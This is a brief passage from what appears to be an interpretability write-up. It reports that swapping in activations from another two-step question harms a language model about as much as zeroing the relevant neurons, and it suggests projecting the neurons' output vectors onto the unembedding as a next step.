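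Unlike with the capital neurons, giving the zeroed neurons in this task activations from another two-step question did about as much damage as zeroing them, so the model relies on values that suit the question. Yavuz did not read these neurons' weights or trace their connections. A next step that takes little compute would be to multiply their output vectors by the unembedding, which would show whether any of them write the right answer directly, as the "an" neuron does.
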